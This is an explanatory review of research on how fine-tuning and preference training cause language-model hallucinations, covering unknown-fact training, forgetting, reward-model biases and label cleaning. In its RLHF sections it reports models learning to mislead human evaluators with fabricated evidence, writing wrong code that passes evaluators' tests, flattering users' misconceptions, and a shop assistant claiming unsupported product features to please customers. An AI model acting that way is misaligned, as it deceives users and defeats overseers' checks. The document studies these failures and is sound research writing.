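Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the idea on PaLM 2-S, a medium-sized Google model, using short questions about facts from Wikidata, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. Before fine-tuning, they asked the model each question with ten different sets of worked examples, collecting one answer by greedy decoding and 16 by sampling for each set. They called a fact HighlyKnown if greedy decoding always got it right (24% of the questions), MaybeKnown if greedy decoding sometimes did (23%), WeaklyKnown if only sampling ever did (17%), and Unknown if all 170 answers were wrong (36%).

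They then fine-tuned the model on equally sized sets with different shares of Unknown facts, and tested it on questions about other facts. The training sets didn't contain the answers, so the model had to use what it already knew.

The effect depended heavily on the length of training. Accuracy usually peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. At that point, a model trained without the unknown examples did about equally well. After 50 passes, the model had memorised every example, and the unknown ones had become harmful. The more of them there were, the further it fell behind a model trained only on the known ones. A simple formula fitted the results well:

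accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned ÷ all examples)

With equal numbers of known and unknown examples, learning all the known ones would add 3.65 percentage points, and memorising all the unknown ones would take away 4.15.

The researchers also trained models on one category at a time. The table gives the models' accuracy on all the test questions and on the HighlyKnown ones alone.

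| Training examples | All questions, best stopping point | All questions, 50 passes | HighlyKnown, best stopping point | HighlyKnown, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After 50 training passes on unknown facts, the model correctly answered barely half of the questions it had reliably answered before. Training on MaybeKnown facts worked best, apparently because it taught the model to retrieve facts it could only recall unreliably.

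Memorising unknown facts also lowered accuracy on seven types of question that were absent from the training data. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at saying who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of answering without knowledge. The effect was smaller than on the question types used in training, with a coefficient of −3.0 instead of −8.3, but known examples also helped less on the new types.

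In another test, half the training facts were Unknown, and the researchers replaced the answers to those with "I don't know". At the best stopping point, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. It therefore got about 36% of all the questions right and 22% wrong, compared with 43% right and 57% wrong for the model trained on the original labels. After 50 passes through the training data, the relabelled model was just as accurate on the questions it answered.

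This is good evidence that true labels can do harm, at least in long training runs. But the study used one model and very short answers, and it doesn't show whether the model had learned to guess or lost some of its knowledge.

### What a model guesses

If models learn to guess, their training examples should also influence what they guess. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that a model learns one "blind guess" for all unfamiliar questions. It can't connect these questions to their answers, but it can lower its loss by learning which answers are common among them. As with the medical summariser's months, the best blind guess gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the unfamiliar examples.

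They tested this by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 2 7B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with options A to D. In one training set, the answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the four letters. In another, half were B and half were C. The answers to familiar questions were spread evenly in both. On familiar test questions, both fine-tuned models favoured the correct letter. As the questions became less familiar, the model trained on the first set moved towards giving all four letters equal probability, and the model trained on the second moved towards an even split between B and C.

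The researchers relabelled the unfamiliar examples in TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions, as "I don't know". The model trained on these labels gave that answer more often as the test questions became less familiar, while a model trained on the true answers gave more wrong answers. A third model, trained with the same number of "I don't know" labels on randomly chosen questions, said "I don't know" about equally often whether or not a question was familiar. Imitation taught the first model both to express uncertainty and when to do so, because the researchers had first found out what the model knew and placed the labels accordingly. According to The Decoder, Schulman thought that imitation could teach a model to express uncertainty but not when to do so.

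Reinforcement learning produced similar behaviour. One version of the MMLU test gave 2 points for a right answer and −3 for either a wrong answer or abstaining. Picking one of the four letters at random earns −1.75 on average, which is better than the −3 for abstaining, and the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining earned 0 instead, it increasingly abstained.

Reward models also make blind guesses. When all the unfamiliar answers in its training data were correct, a reward model learned to give unfamiliar answers high scores, even if they were wrong. Kang and colleagues therefore trained a more cautious reward model on answers from the same base model, which was mostly wrong about unfamiliar subjects. When they used it to train a model to write short biographies, 64% of the facts in them were true, compared with 53% using a reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers and 47%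 using supervised fine-tuning alone.

### Forgetting as another explanation

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, argue that much of the harm comes from damage to what the model already knew. They count a hallucination only when a model gives a wrong answer to a question it answered correctly before fine-tuning. Most of their experiments used Qwen 2.5-1.5B, a small Alibaba model, with 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model memorised the unknown ones. When they trained the model only on known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

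To find the cause, they taught the model the countries of invented places. Some places had realistic names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned every new fact in both cases. With a million realistic names, its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points. With codes, it fell by at most 4 points, regardless of how many the model learned. Names that mixed the two caused losses in between. With 10,000 new facts, accuracy fell by 10.3 points for realistic names, 7.2 when one piece of each name came from a code, 3.8 when two did, and 2.1 for codes alone.

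If the model were simply running out of room, a million codes should have displaced old facts too. The researchers instead blame interference between similar names. In their simplified account, the model represents each place name by a list of numbers, k, and each possible answer by another list, u. Learning one new fact changes the score of answer y for an old place by

change = η × [u(y) · (u(new answer) − ū)] × [k(new place) · k(old place)]

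Here η is the size of the training step, ū is the average of the answers the model expected, and each dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding up the results. The last bracket is large if the model represents the two places similarly. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also makes the model more inclined to place Milan in Greece, while using a code instead of a name has much less effect on Milan. The derivation makes some unrealistic assumptions, such as that no two new facts share an answer, and the researchers use it only to predict which names do more harm.

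Their remedy is self-distillation. They train the model for one pass on known facts, keep a frozen copy as the teacher, and then train on all the facts with an extra penalty:

loss = log loss on the labels + λ × (divergence between the teacher's and the student's next-word probabilities)

Unlike the teacher in the mathematics experiments, this one has no extra information. It only keeps the student's probabilities close to what they were. With λ set to 1, accuracy on the old facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model still learned 93.4% of the new facts, compared with 94.6% in ordinary training. Penalizing changes to the weights worked much less well. If the developer doesn't need the model to learn new facts, another option is to train only its attention layers, which kept accuracy on the old facts at 93% while the model learned only 1% of the new ones.

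### Can both explanations hold?

Learned guessing affects questions the model never knew the answer to, whereas forgetting affects questions it used to get right. A developer can reduce guessing by changing the labels. To prevent forgetting, they could keep the same labels and protect what the model already knows.

Kaplan and colleagues think the results with codes are hard to reconcile with learned guessing, because codes and realistic names gave the model equal practice at answering questions it knew nothing about. The results do count against the idea that such practice makes a model guess at everything. But Kang and colleagues' models guessed mainly when a question was unfamiliar. Codes look nothing like the names of real places, so a guessing habit learned from codes might not carry over to questions about Milan, even if one learned from a realistic name like Bergadena would. The experiment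 also tested only facts the model had known, so it could not detect extra guessing about facts the model had never known. The success of self-distillation doesn't settle the matter either, since keeping a model close to its earlier outputs could also hold back a guessing habit.

But forgetting doesn't explain Kang and colleagues' results. Losing some facts would not make a model favour B and C, or output "I don't know" mainly when a question was unfamiliar.

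A better test would start with a model that already admits ignorance and teach it new facts about either codes or realistic names. Researchers would then ask it about facts it had known before the training and facts it had never known. If the cause is learned guessing, the model should admit ignorance less often about the facts it had never known. If the cause is interference, it should make mistakes about known places with names similar to the new ones, and its wrong answers should come from the new facts, such as Greece for Milan. Researchers could also repeat the failed questions with worked examples in the prompt. If the model then answered correctly, that would show it still had the facts and had only failed to retrieve them.

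Kaplan and colleagues accept that the explanations are not mutually exclusive. The two effects could also happen at different times, because a model picks up the form of an answer in the first pass or two but starts forgetting only as it memorises new facts. Stopping training early might therefore prevent the forgetting but not the guessing. Gekhman and colleagues found no harm from unknown facts at the best stopping point, but they measured accuracy, which doesn't penalise a model for guessing instead of abstaining.

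Other mechanisms may also contribute. *PRISM* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Ghosal and others that found fine-tuning on poorly stored facts weakened the influence of a question's subject. Models then gave generic answers even when they had stored the right one. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a finding that newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

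### Ordinary chatbot training

Most of this evidence comes from one-line questions and unusually long training. Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned their small model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. After ordinary training, accuracy on known facts was 7.4 points below the highest level in any of their runs, compared with 1.7 points below it after self-distillation. But ordinary training lowered accuracy by only 2.6 points from its starting level, or about six questions out of 229.

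Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, changed the labels instead. They took 3,468 crowd-written conversations and split the answers into separate claims. For each factual claim, they asked Qwen3-4B five questions, sampled two answers to each, and kept the claim only if the model could recall it fairly consistently. About a fifth of the factual claims failed this test. Another model then rewrote the answers without the failed claims, or replaced an answer with a refusal if too little remained.

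The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-4B on the original answers and another on the rewritten answers, then asked each for biographies of 500 people. Training on the rewritten answers raised the share of claims that Wikipedia supported from 36.0% to 56.2%, and the number of refusals from 4 to 252. The refusals in the training data probably account for some of this change, though the researchers report that varying only the share of known claims also had an effect. Supported claims fell by about half, from 5,061 to 2,561, while unsupported claims fell from roughly 9,000 to 2,000.

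## Preference data that favours fuller and more confident answers

RLHF can teach a chatbot to add details that none of its written labels contain, because raters tend to favour longer, more confident and more agreeable answers. Whether this leads to more false statements seems to depend mostly on whether raters can check what they read.

### From a rater's choice to a trained chatbot

Suppose a rater chooses between two answers, A and B, to which the reward model gives the scores r_A and r_B. The Bradley-Terry model turns the gap between the scores into the chance that the rater picks A:

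P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If the scores are equal, A has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises that chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The loss is again log loss, but the label is a choice instead of a text.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues built the reward model from a fine-tuned chatbot, replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single number. Contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The reward model predicted the contractors' choices about 72% of the time, close to the rate at which contractors agreed with each other, about 73%.

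RLHF then trains the chatbot to maximise

average reward − λ × (divergence from the chatbot before RLHF)

The second term is a penalty that stops training for a high score from moving the chatbot too far from where it started. A larger λ keeps it closer.

### Random mistakes and shared preferences

Suppose a share p of raters mean to choose A, but in a share e of all comparisons the rater clicks the wrong button. The share of recorded choices that favour A is then

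(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

If p is 0.8 and e is 0.2, A wins 68% of the comparisons instead of 80%. Its lead in reward shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75, but A would keep some lead for any e below one half. With enough comparisons, the reward model puts the answers in the right order despite the mistakes.

A preference that many raters share does not cancel out in this way. Suppose answer B is the same as answer A but adds an invented detail, such as the year a company was founded. Suppose also that 20% of raters check the year and always choose A, while the other 80% don't check, find B more informative and choose it 70% of the time. B then wins 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%, of the comparisons, and its advantage in reward is log(0.56 ÷ 0.44), or about 0.24.

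Collecting more data measures this bias more precisely but does not reduce it. With 100 comparisons, the typical sampling error in B's share is about five percentage points. With 10,000, it is half a point, and the data can give the reward model strong evidence for scoring the invented year as an improvement. B loses its advantage only when about 29% of raters check.

The reward model receives only the text of the answers, so it cannot separate raters who checked from those who didn't. It averages over both groups, much as the medical summariser averaged over the months it could not learn.

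The next stage of training can magnify this advantage of 0.24. If training fully optimises the objective above, it multiplies the chatbot's odds of writing B instead of A by exp(reward advantage ÷ λ). *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) sets λ to 0.04 in its standard runs and 0.12 in a more cautious version. The table applies both values to a chatbot that includes the invented detail in 5% of its answers before RLHF.

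| Raters who check | Comparisons B wins | B's reward advantage | Answers with the detail after RLHF, λ = 0.04 | Answers with the detail after RLHF, λ = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 0.85 | Nearly 100% | 98% |
| 10% | 63% | 0.53 | Nearly 100% | 82% |
| 20% | 56% | 0.24 | 96% | 28% |
| 30% | 49% | −0.04 | 2% | 4% |
| 40% | 42% | −0.32 | Almost none | 0.4% |

With the weaker penalty, raising the share of raters who check from 20% to 30% nearly eliminates invention. The change would be less abrupt in real training, which usually stops before this point and uses answers that differ in more than one detail.

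Raters also check some subjects more than others. If they check sums but not founding dates, a reward model could learn to penalise invented figures in arithmetic but reward them in company histories. The chatbot would then embellish mainly on subjects that raters don't check.

### Longer answers

Singhal and colleagues used three sets of preferences: human judgements of long answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on a technical question site, and conversations in which a program supplied the preferences. RLHF made the chatbot's answers longer in every case. On WebGPT, the average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens.

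The researchers compared answers of similar length from before and after RLHF to see how much of the gain in reward came from length. Only 2% of the gain remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on the conversations and 53% on the technical questions, where the answers were already close to the length limit.

They then dropped the reward model and rewarded the chatbot for approaching a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting chatbot beat the pre-RLHF chatbot in 56% of comparisons, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. On the other two datasets, the length reward did about as well as ordinary RLHF. Language models judged these comparisons, and they may favour length too. But they did not judge on length alone, because the longest of eight answers from the pre-RLHF WebGPT chatbot won only 48% of the time.

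The raters' own preference for length was mild. On WebGPT they chose the longer answer in 55.7% of pairs, almost the same margin as B's in the example. Yet the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Singhal and colleagues found that it learned very little from most pairs, and that the pairs it did predict confidently mostly followed the rule that longer is better. Reward models can therefore exaggerate a weak preference before the chatbot has begun to train on it. (Balancing the data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones helped on the technical questions, but not reliably elsewhere.)

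The researchers did not count false statements, so these results don't show that the longer answers were less true. Extra length gives a chatbot more chances to be wrong. If each claim had a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others, 23% of answers with five claims would contain an error, compared with 40% of answers with ten. Counting answers with errors would therefore show a large increase, even though the chatbot was just as accurate on each claim.

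### More confident answers

Confidence, by contrast, matters because it can stop raters from noticing errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers judge news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group marked specific errors in 900 texts, and another rated the same texts from 1 to 5 on whatever they thought important.

Refusing to answer lowered the rating most, much more than factual errors or misrepresenting information in the request. A chatbot trained on ratings like these would learn that a wrong answer lowers its rating less than no answer, which is bad when it can't answer the question.

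In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models a hidden instruction to write either authoritatively or cautiously. They also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves, to estimate how many errors there really were. The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, more in the assertive texts and fewer in the cautious ones. They thought the cautious texts had more factual errors than ordinary texts, whereas the researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers acknowledge that their own checks were not strictly unbiased, but these are probably closer to the truth than a crowdworker's quick judgement.

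In the earlier example, a confident tone would lower the share of raters who catch the invented year. If 35% would catch it in a hesitant answer but only 20% in a confident one, the tone alone would make the invention help the answer's chances of being preferred instead of hurting them.

It is less clear how much RLHF itself increases confidence. Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and rated quality, but this may be because better answers sound more assertive. They also found that Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than a model from Cohere at the same level of quality. But the two models differ in many other ways, and the researchers call this evidence preliminary.

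### Answers that agree with the user

A chatbot that agrees with a user's mistake often has to make up reasons for it. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for the source of this agreement in 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's published preference data. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as how truthful or assertive they were. A statistical model using these features correctly predicted the rater's choice 71.3% of the time, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data.

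No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, but truthfulness also made raters more likely to prefer an answer.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot, on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the persuasive answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the persuasive answer still scored higher 45% of the time. The persuasive answers were unusually strong because the researchers had selected each one from 4,096 attempts. Still, the two kinds of correction were equally true, so the reward model must have given a lot of weight to how full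 an answer was.

Crowdworkers also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The researchers deliberately gave them no internet access or other means of checking facts, to imitate people supervising a model outside their own expertise.

These preferences had mixed effects on the chatbot's sycophancy. When the researchers used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two kinds of sycophancy became less common, but two kinds became more common during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning started, so earlier training must also have contributed.

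More recent work also suggests that the effect is limited. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined Anthropic's data and two other preference datasets, this time accounting for whether the user's claim was valid. Raters chose slightly more agreeable answers on average, but there were many ties, and the preference for agreement was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

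### False claims that raters accept

The studies of length, confidence and agreement mostly show what raters reward. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how this affects the truth of a model's answers by having people evaluate the same models before and after RLHF. In one task, a seven-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote computer programs. Evaluators had three minutes per question and ten per program. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, far more than most people can read in three minutes.

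The researchers tried two reward models for the questions. One was trained on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, to imitate how the evaluators checked code. RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy in any of the three cases. The table shows how the evaluators' approval changed. The last two columns cover only tasks the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

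| Reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Two simple program tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators spent at least as much time on the outputs from after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests for the programs, so they were not making less effort. Giving the original raters more time does not seem to be enough either, because the people who supplied the judgements for the first reward model had no time limit.

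Both versions of the question-answering model made up evidence. Before RLHF, the evidence was sometimes nonsensical or had little to do with the chosen answer, but afterwards it was more convincing. In one case, the model supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with quotations full of economic statistics, which Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated. The evaluator agreed with the answer and cited the statistics as a reason. RLHF changed the programs in a similar way, in that wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote and were harder to read.

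As a control, the researchers trained models with a reward for being correct. These models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the cause is the gap between what raters approve and what is true, rather than reinforcement learning in general. In the main experiment, false answers became more convincing, but accuracy hardly changed, so the study can't show that false answers became more common.

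*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) did find a large increase in false and unsupported claims when Meta's Llama-3-8b was trained with RLHF aimed at the customer's immediate satisfaction. The test imitates a shop in which a customer sees only the prices and asks an assistant whether a product has some feature. The assistant's information may confirm that the product has the feature, rule it out, or do neither.

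When the information didn't show whether the product had the feature, the assistant said that it did in 20.9% of cases before RLHF and 84.5% afterwards. It expressed uncertainty 9.7% of the time, down from 62.3%. When the information showed that the product lacked the feature, the assistant claimed it anyway in 67.9% of cases, up from 11.8%. Customers were happier after RLHF, and more than 80% of the responses now received the top rating.

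The open cases are the clearest examples of embellishment, since nothing in the assistant's input supports the claim. Liang and colleagues also asked the model multiple-choice questions about the products and recorded the probability it gave each option. These probabilities changed much less than its statements to customers, so here, too, the model had not simply lost track of the facts.

The shop is close to a worst case, because a customer who sees only the price can't check anything before giving a rating. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios with 100 kinds of assistant, RLHF raised the rate of unverified claims by about 9 percentage points, compared with about 56 in the shop. The rise was about 4 points on political questions. A language model counted the claims for these figures, and its agreement with human judges ranged from modest to good, depending on the category.

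### Feedback that made models more truthful

*Truthful AI* (2021), an early proposal for AI systems that don't lie, argued that human feedback could make models more truthful or less. If the feedback reliably penalises falsehoods, a model may learn to be truthful. But people may mark a false statement as true when it is too complex for them to evaluate. The studies in which RLHF reduced false statements mostly fit this account.

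InstructGPT is the best-known example. On tasks with a source text, such as summarization, it made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The contractors who labelled its training data could check answers to these tasks against the source. Ouyang and colleagues had also selected the contractors with a screening test and given them detailed instructions.

InstructGPT also gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. When the prompt told the models to say "I have no comment" if they were uncertain, InstructGPT was more likely than GPT-3 to give that response instead of a false answer.

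These comparisons are limited evidence about the effect of preference data. GPT-3 had not been fine-tuned, so the gains include the effect of supervised fine-tuning, and the largest version did better with supervised fine-tuning alone than with preference training added. The contractors also put helpfulness first when they ranked answers for training, and put truthfulness first only in the final evaluation.

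In *The Dawn After the Dark*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) made every preference depend on the facts. They had GPT-4 list the false statements in a chatbot's answer and rewrite the answer, repeating this up to five times or until it found none. They then trained the reward model to score the corrected answer above the original. This is like having the rater in the earlier example always check the facts, although the checks are only as accurate as GPT-4.

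The researchers used this reward to train two small chatbots, Alpaca and Vicuna, and tested them on 1,000 new questions. On general questions, the share of Alpaca's answers with at least one false statement fell from 65.3% to 55.3%, and Vicuna's fell from 64.5% to 53.8%. On science questions, both improved by only about one percentage point. GPT-4 also graded the test, so it could have missed the same kinds of errors that it missed during training.

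The answers also became more concise. In education, the share of Alpaca's answers with a false statement fell from 78.8% to 64.0%, but the average share of false statements within an answer fell only from 28.9% to 26.3%. Alpaca had become somewhat more accurate, but much of the improvement probably came from shorter answers.

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) found the opposite result in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, using preferences that had no such check. They trained four models with up to seven billion parameters on Anthropic's general-purpose data. Accuracy on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA fell by 25% on average. Most of the fall came before any reinforcement learning, when the models learned to imitate the answers that raters had chosen. A rater's preference for an unsupported answer can therefore do harm both by making that answer a training label and by later raising its reward.

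These results differ mostly because the raters differed in what they could check, and partly because the studies used different models and measured truth differently. A cleaner experiment would keep the questions and the chatbot the same and vary only the share of raters who can check the answers.

### Reward models in 2026

Newer reward models differ from older ones more in how they treat length than in how they treat confidence. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the leader on a standard benchmark. Four were recent and one was from 2023.

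The test for length used school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a padded correct answer almost three times as long. The older model picked the correct answer over the wrong one more often when the correct answer was padded. Several of the newer models did so less often, so they sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

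To test confidence, the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. When both answers were wrong, all five reward models favoured the one without the hedge. When the correct answer had the hedge, their accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. Training a chatbot on such rewards would favour unhedged answers, even when they are likely to be wrong.

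The reward models did contain information about which answers were doubtful. Fein and colleagues removed the direction in each model's internal values that corresponded to hedging. Each model then favoured the direct answer on questions it had ranked correctly and the hedged answer on those it had got wrong. The same method reduced the length bias but did not work well for sycophancy, which did not correspond to any single direction.

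Correcting one bias may also strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that a correction for length is most likely to interact with sycophancy and expressed confidence. A chatbot that can no longer raise its score by writing more might raise it by sounding more confident. The paper also cites a 2026 study by Wang and others, which found that reward models favoured answers with hallucinated supporting details. *Reward Bias Substitution* counts this bias, the one in the founding-year example, among those still present in the best reward models.

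Many developers now use AI raters instead of people, but these check only what they are told to check. When Li and colleagues had GPT-4 look for false statements, those statements declined. Another common approach is to score each answer against a rubric, a list of things that a good answer should include or avoid. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work by Mahmoud and others in which criteria for including something carried 90.2% of the weight. Longer answers to the same prompt met more of these criteria but did no better on the criteria for leaving something out. The trained model's answers grew longer. Under such a rubric, a chatbot can gain much by adding a detail that might be on the list, and it loses little if the detail is invented.

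## Cleaning labels and adding examples of silence

A developer who finds unsupported content in training labels can drop the affected examples, delete only the unsupported part, or rewrite the label. Dropping examples was enough to stop Whisper from guessing speaker names, because OpenAI had plenty of transcripts without names. In many datasets, though, most labels contain something unsupported, and dropping them all would leave too little to train on.

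The medical summaries with search dates show the trade-off. Dropping every summary that has a date would leave 20 of the 100 examples, and those 20 might all come from one publisher. Deleting the sentence with the date would keep all 100 and lose very little, because that sentence stands alone at the end. Most additions are harder to cut out cleanly. Rewriting could replace the date with a statement that the source doesn't give one, which would teach the model something useful to write instead. But it takes the most work, and the person or model doing it can make new mistakes. (Dušek and colleagues changed the inputs to match the labels, which is easiest when the input is a short record that a script can edit.)

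### Three treatments of the same hospital records

*Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (Adams, Shing and colleagues, 2022) compared these options on hospital records. The input was all the notes staff wrote during a patient's stay, about 7,500 tokens on average, and the label was the summary of the stay in the discharge report. Only 60% of the diagnoses, drugs, procedures and other medical entities in the labels appeared in the notes.

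To find the unsupported sentences, the researchers used software to extract medical entities from the label sentences and looked for each entity in the notes. They also matched every label sentence with up to five sentences from the notes and used BERTScore to measure how similar they were in meaning. A sentence counted as supported if it had no unsupported entities and a similarity of at least 0.75. About 41% of the roughly one million sentences met both conditions.

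Each test caught errors that the other missed. According to one label, a patient's chest tube came out "without complications". The notes described the removal in similar words but did not mention complications, so the label failed only the entity test. According to another label, social workers had followed a patient after a stillbirth. The notes mentioned the stillbirth but no social workers, and the label failed only the similarity test.

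Nobody had a collection of unsupported sentences paired with good rewrites, so the researchers made one. They took supported sentences, deleted some words and swapped some medical entities for others, and trained a model to recover the originals using the notes. They then used this model to generate ten versions of each unsupported sentence and kept the one that scored best on an automatic measure. In one original label, a coughing patient had received two kinds of Robitussin, which the notes did not mention. The rewrite kept the cough, removed the medicine and added that the patient was on a breathing machine, which was in the notes. The patient had probably received the medicine, so the new label lost a true fact that the model could not have found in the notes.

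The researchers trained the same summariser on each version of the labels. In the table, "unsupported entities" is the share of entities in the model's summaries that do not appear in the notes. "Supported sentences" is the share of sentences in those summaries that an entailment classifier marked as supported. "Coverage" is the share of the supported entities in the hospital's own summary that the model also included.

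| Treatment of the labels | Unsupported entities | Supported sentences | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 48.4% | 48.2% |
| Drop poorly supported summaries | 18.4% | 61.6% | 46.9% |
| Ignore unsupported entities in the loss | 33.8% | 55.0% | 47.7% |
| Loss truncation (ignore high-loss examples) | 36.3% | 51.7% | 47.4% |
| Replace unsupported sentences with sentences from the notes | 5.4% | 78.6% | 52.4% |
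| Rewrite, staying close to the notes | 3.8% | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| Rewrite more freely | 5.6% | 76.3% | 57.1% |

With untreated labels, the model's rate of unsupported entities was close to the 40% in the labels themselves. Dropping summaries halved that rate but slightly reduced coverage. Ignoring the unsupported entities in the loss, a form of deletion, helped much less, probably because the words around each entity stayed in the label. A model that has learned to write "was given" still has to name a drug. Rewriting removed about 90% of the unsupported entities and also improved coverage.

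These figures probably overstate the advantage of rewriting, since the researchers used the same entity matching to choose which sentences to rewrite and to score the summaries. A clinician who compared summaries for ten patients saw a smaller advantage. On a scale from 1 to 5, the clinician rated the summaries' consistency with the notes at 1.5 when the model was trained on untreated labels, 3.2 after dropping and 3.5 after the freer rewriting. Dropping made the summaries less fluent (3.3, down from 3.9), which the researchers attributed to the smaller training set. Rewriting kept them fluent but lowered their coherence from 3.5 to 2.7, perhaps because the rewriting model rewrote each sentence without regard to its place in the summary. Ten patients is a small sample, but reading their notes took the clinician four full days.

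### Rewriting by hand

People can find errors that software misses. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024), Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues had two sixth-year medical students check 100 summaries that doctors had written for patients, and the students marked 286 unsupported passages. The researchers removed or replaced these passages, then fine-tuned one copy of Llama 2 70B on the original summaries and another on the cleaned ones.

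The first model's summaries averaged 2.60 unsupported passages, close to the 2.86 in its labels. The second model's summaries averaged 1.55 and left out no more key facts than the first's. The test covered only 20 patients, and the counts varied a lot between them, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Cleaning the labels also didn't solve the problem. Both models, for example, wrongly told the same patient to keep taking antibiotics at home.

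GPT-4 received five examples in its prompt instead of further training. It averaged 0.70 unsupported passages with the original examples, 0.40 with cleaned examples and 0.45 with no examples. So for the stronger model, cleaning mostly undid the harm caused by the original examples. As with InstructGPT and the BBC sentences, a developer might do as well with no examples as with cleaned ones.

Each student needed 12 to 18 minutes per summary, and on average they agreed on only 1.55 of the 2.86 passages in a doctor's summary. Automatic detection did far worse. GPT-4 found about 21% of the passages, and only 20% of those it flagged were correct. A method based on medical entities found 16%, and only 7% of its flags were correct. Adams and colleagues sorted sentences, which is easier than marking exact passages, but these results suggest that an entity-based filter would still leave a good deal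 of unsupported content.

In a much larger project, *FaithDial* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022), trained crowdworkers corrected 5,649 conversations from the chatbot dataset Wizard of Wikipedia. They rewrote individual replies because dropping them would have left gaps in the conversations. They changed 84.7% of the replies and 28.1% of the other speaker's lines, often because those lines no longer made sense after the new reply.

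The workers had to replace unsupported content with information from the text, in their own words. If the text didn't contain the answer to a question, they had to write a reply that admitted this and then offered something relevant. In one original conversation, someone asks a crowdworker whether they surf, and the crowdworker claims to love it. In the corrected version, the bot explains that it can't surf and describes how surfers ride a wave. In a sample of 45 conversations, about half contained questions that couldn't be answered from the text. The new labels therefore removed unsupported claims and gave the model many examples of how to reply when the text didn't contain an answer.

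In a check of 500 corrected replies, 94.4% were faithful, compared with 20.9% in the original dataset. The researchers fine-tuned T5, a Google language model, on each dataset, and human judges read 200 replies from each resulting model. Hallucinations fell from 55.8% with the original data to 23.2% with the corrected data. The judges also found the replies from the model trained on corrected data more cooperative, more engaging and less reliant on copying, although it was trained on about a third as much data.

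The comparison suggests that the labels caused more than half of the hallucinations in T5's replies. It also shows that labels are not the whole explanation, because hallucinations were about four times as common in the second model's replies as in its training labels.

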